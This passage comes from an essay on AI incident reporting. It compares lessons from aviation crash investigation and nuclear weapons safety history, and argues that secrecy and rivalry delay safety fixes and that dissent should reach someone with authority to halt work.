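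Civil aviation and nuclear power illustrate most of these lessons too, in some ways better. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence, but it doesn't write the rules or sell aircraft. Its findings on the cause of a crash can't be used in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier to separate learning from blame. Aviation also has millions of flights a year to measure its progress against. It is probably a better starting point than the Pentagon for designing an AI incident-reporting system.

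But airlines don't usually think that grounding a faulty aircraft will help an enemy win a war, and crashes are hard to hide from passengers and journalists. The history of nuclear weapons shows what happens to the same practices when there is a powerful rival and much of the evidence is secret. The review groups, minority opinions and annual reports all existed and looked respectable on paper, but they didn't get the SRAM-A missile off alert until a senator happened to visit and a newspaper published the story.

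Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe studied the early attempts to control the atomic bomb and concluded that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside organisations and undermine the trust needed for cooperation. AI companies already keep a lot secret for commercial reasons. If governments start classifying frontier models because of competition with China, the nuclear weapons record will become more relevant to AI and the aviation record less so.

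The safety of older nuclear weapons got serious attention only as the Cold War was ending. The House Armed Services Committee's panel thought this delay happened because Cold War programmes had put military requirements and new weapons ahead of safety. If rivalry was the main obstacle, AI developers may not take safety warnings seriously until their race is over, which would be worryingly late.

However, the Polaris and Sprint faults came to light in the early 1970s, while the Cold War was still on, and the military fixed them within a few years. One difference is that both disputes reached Walske, who had written the safety limits and was prepared to overrule the services, while Peurifoy's warnings went to officials who took offence or asked for another study. These are only three cases, and Walske's needed narrower fixes. But they suggest that a dissenting report should go to someone who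 has the power to stop the work and isn't responsible for finishing it on time.
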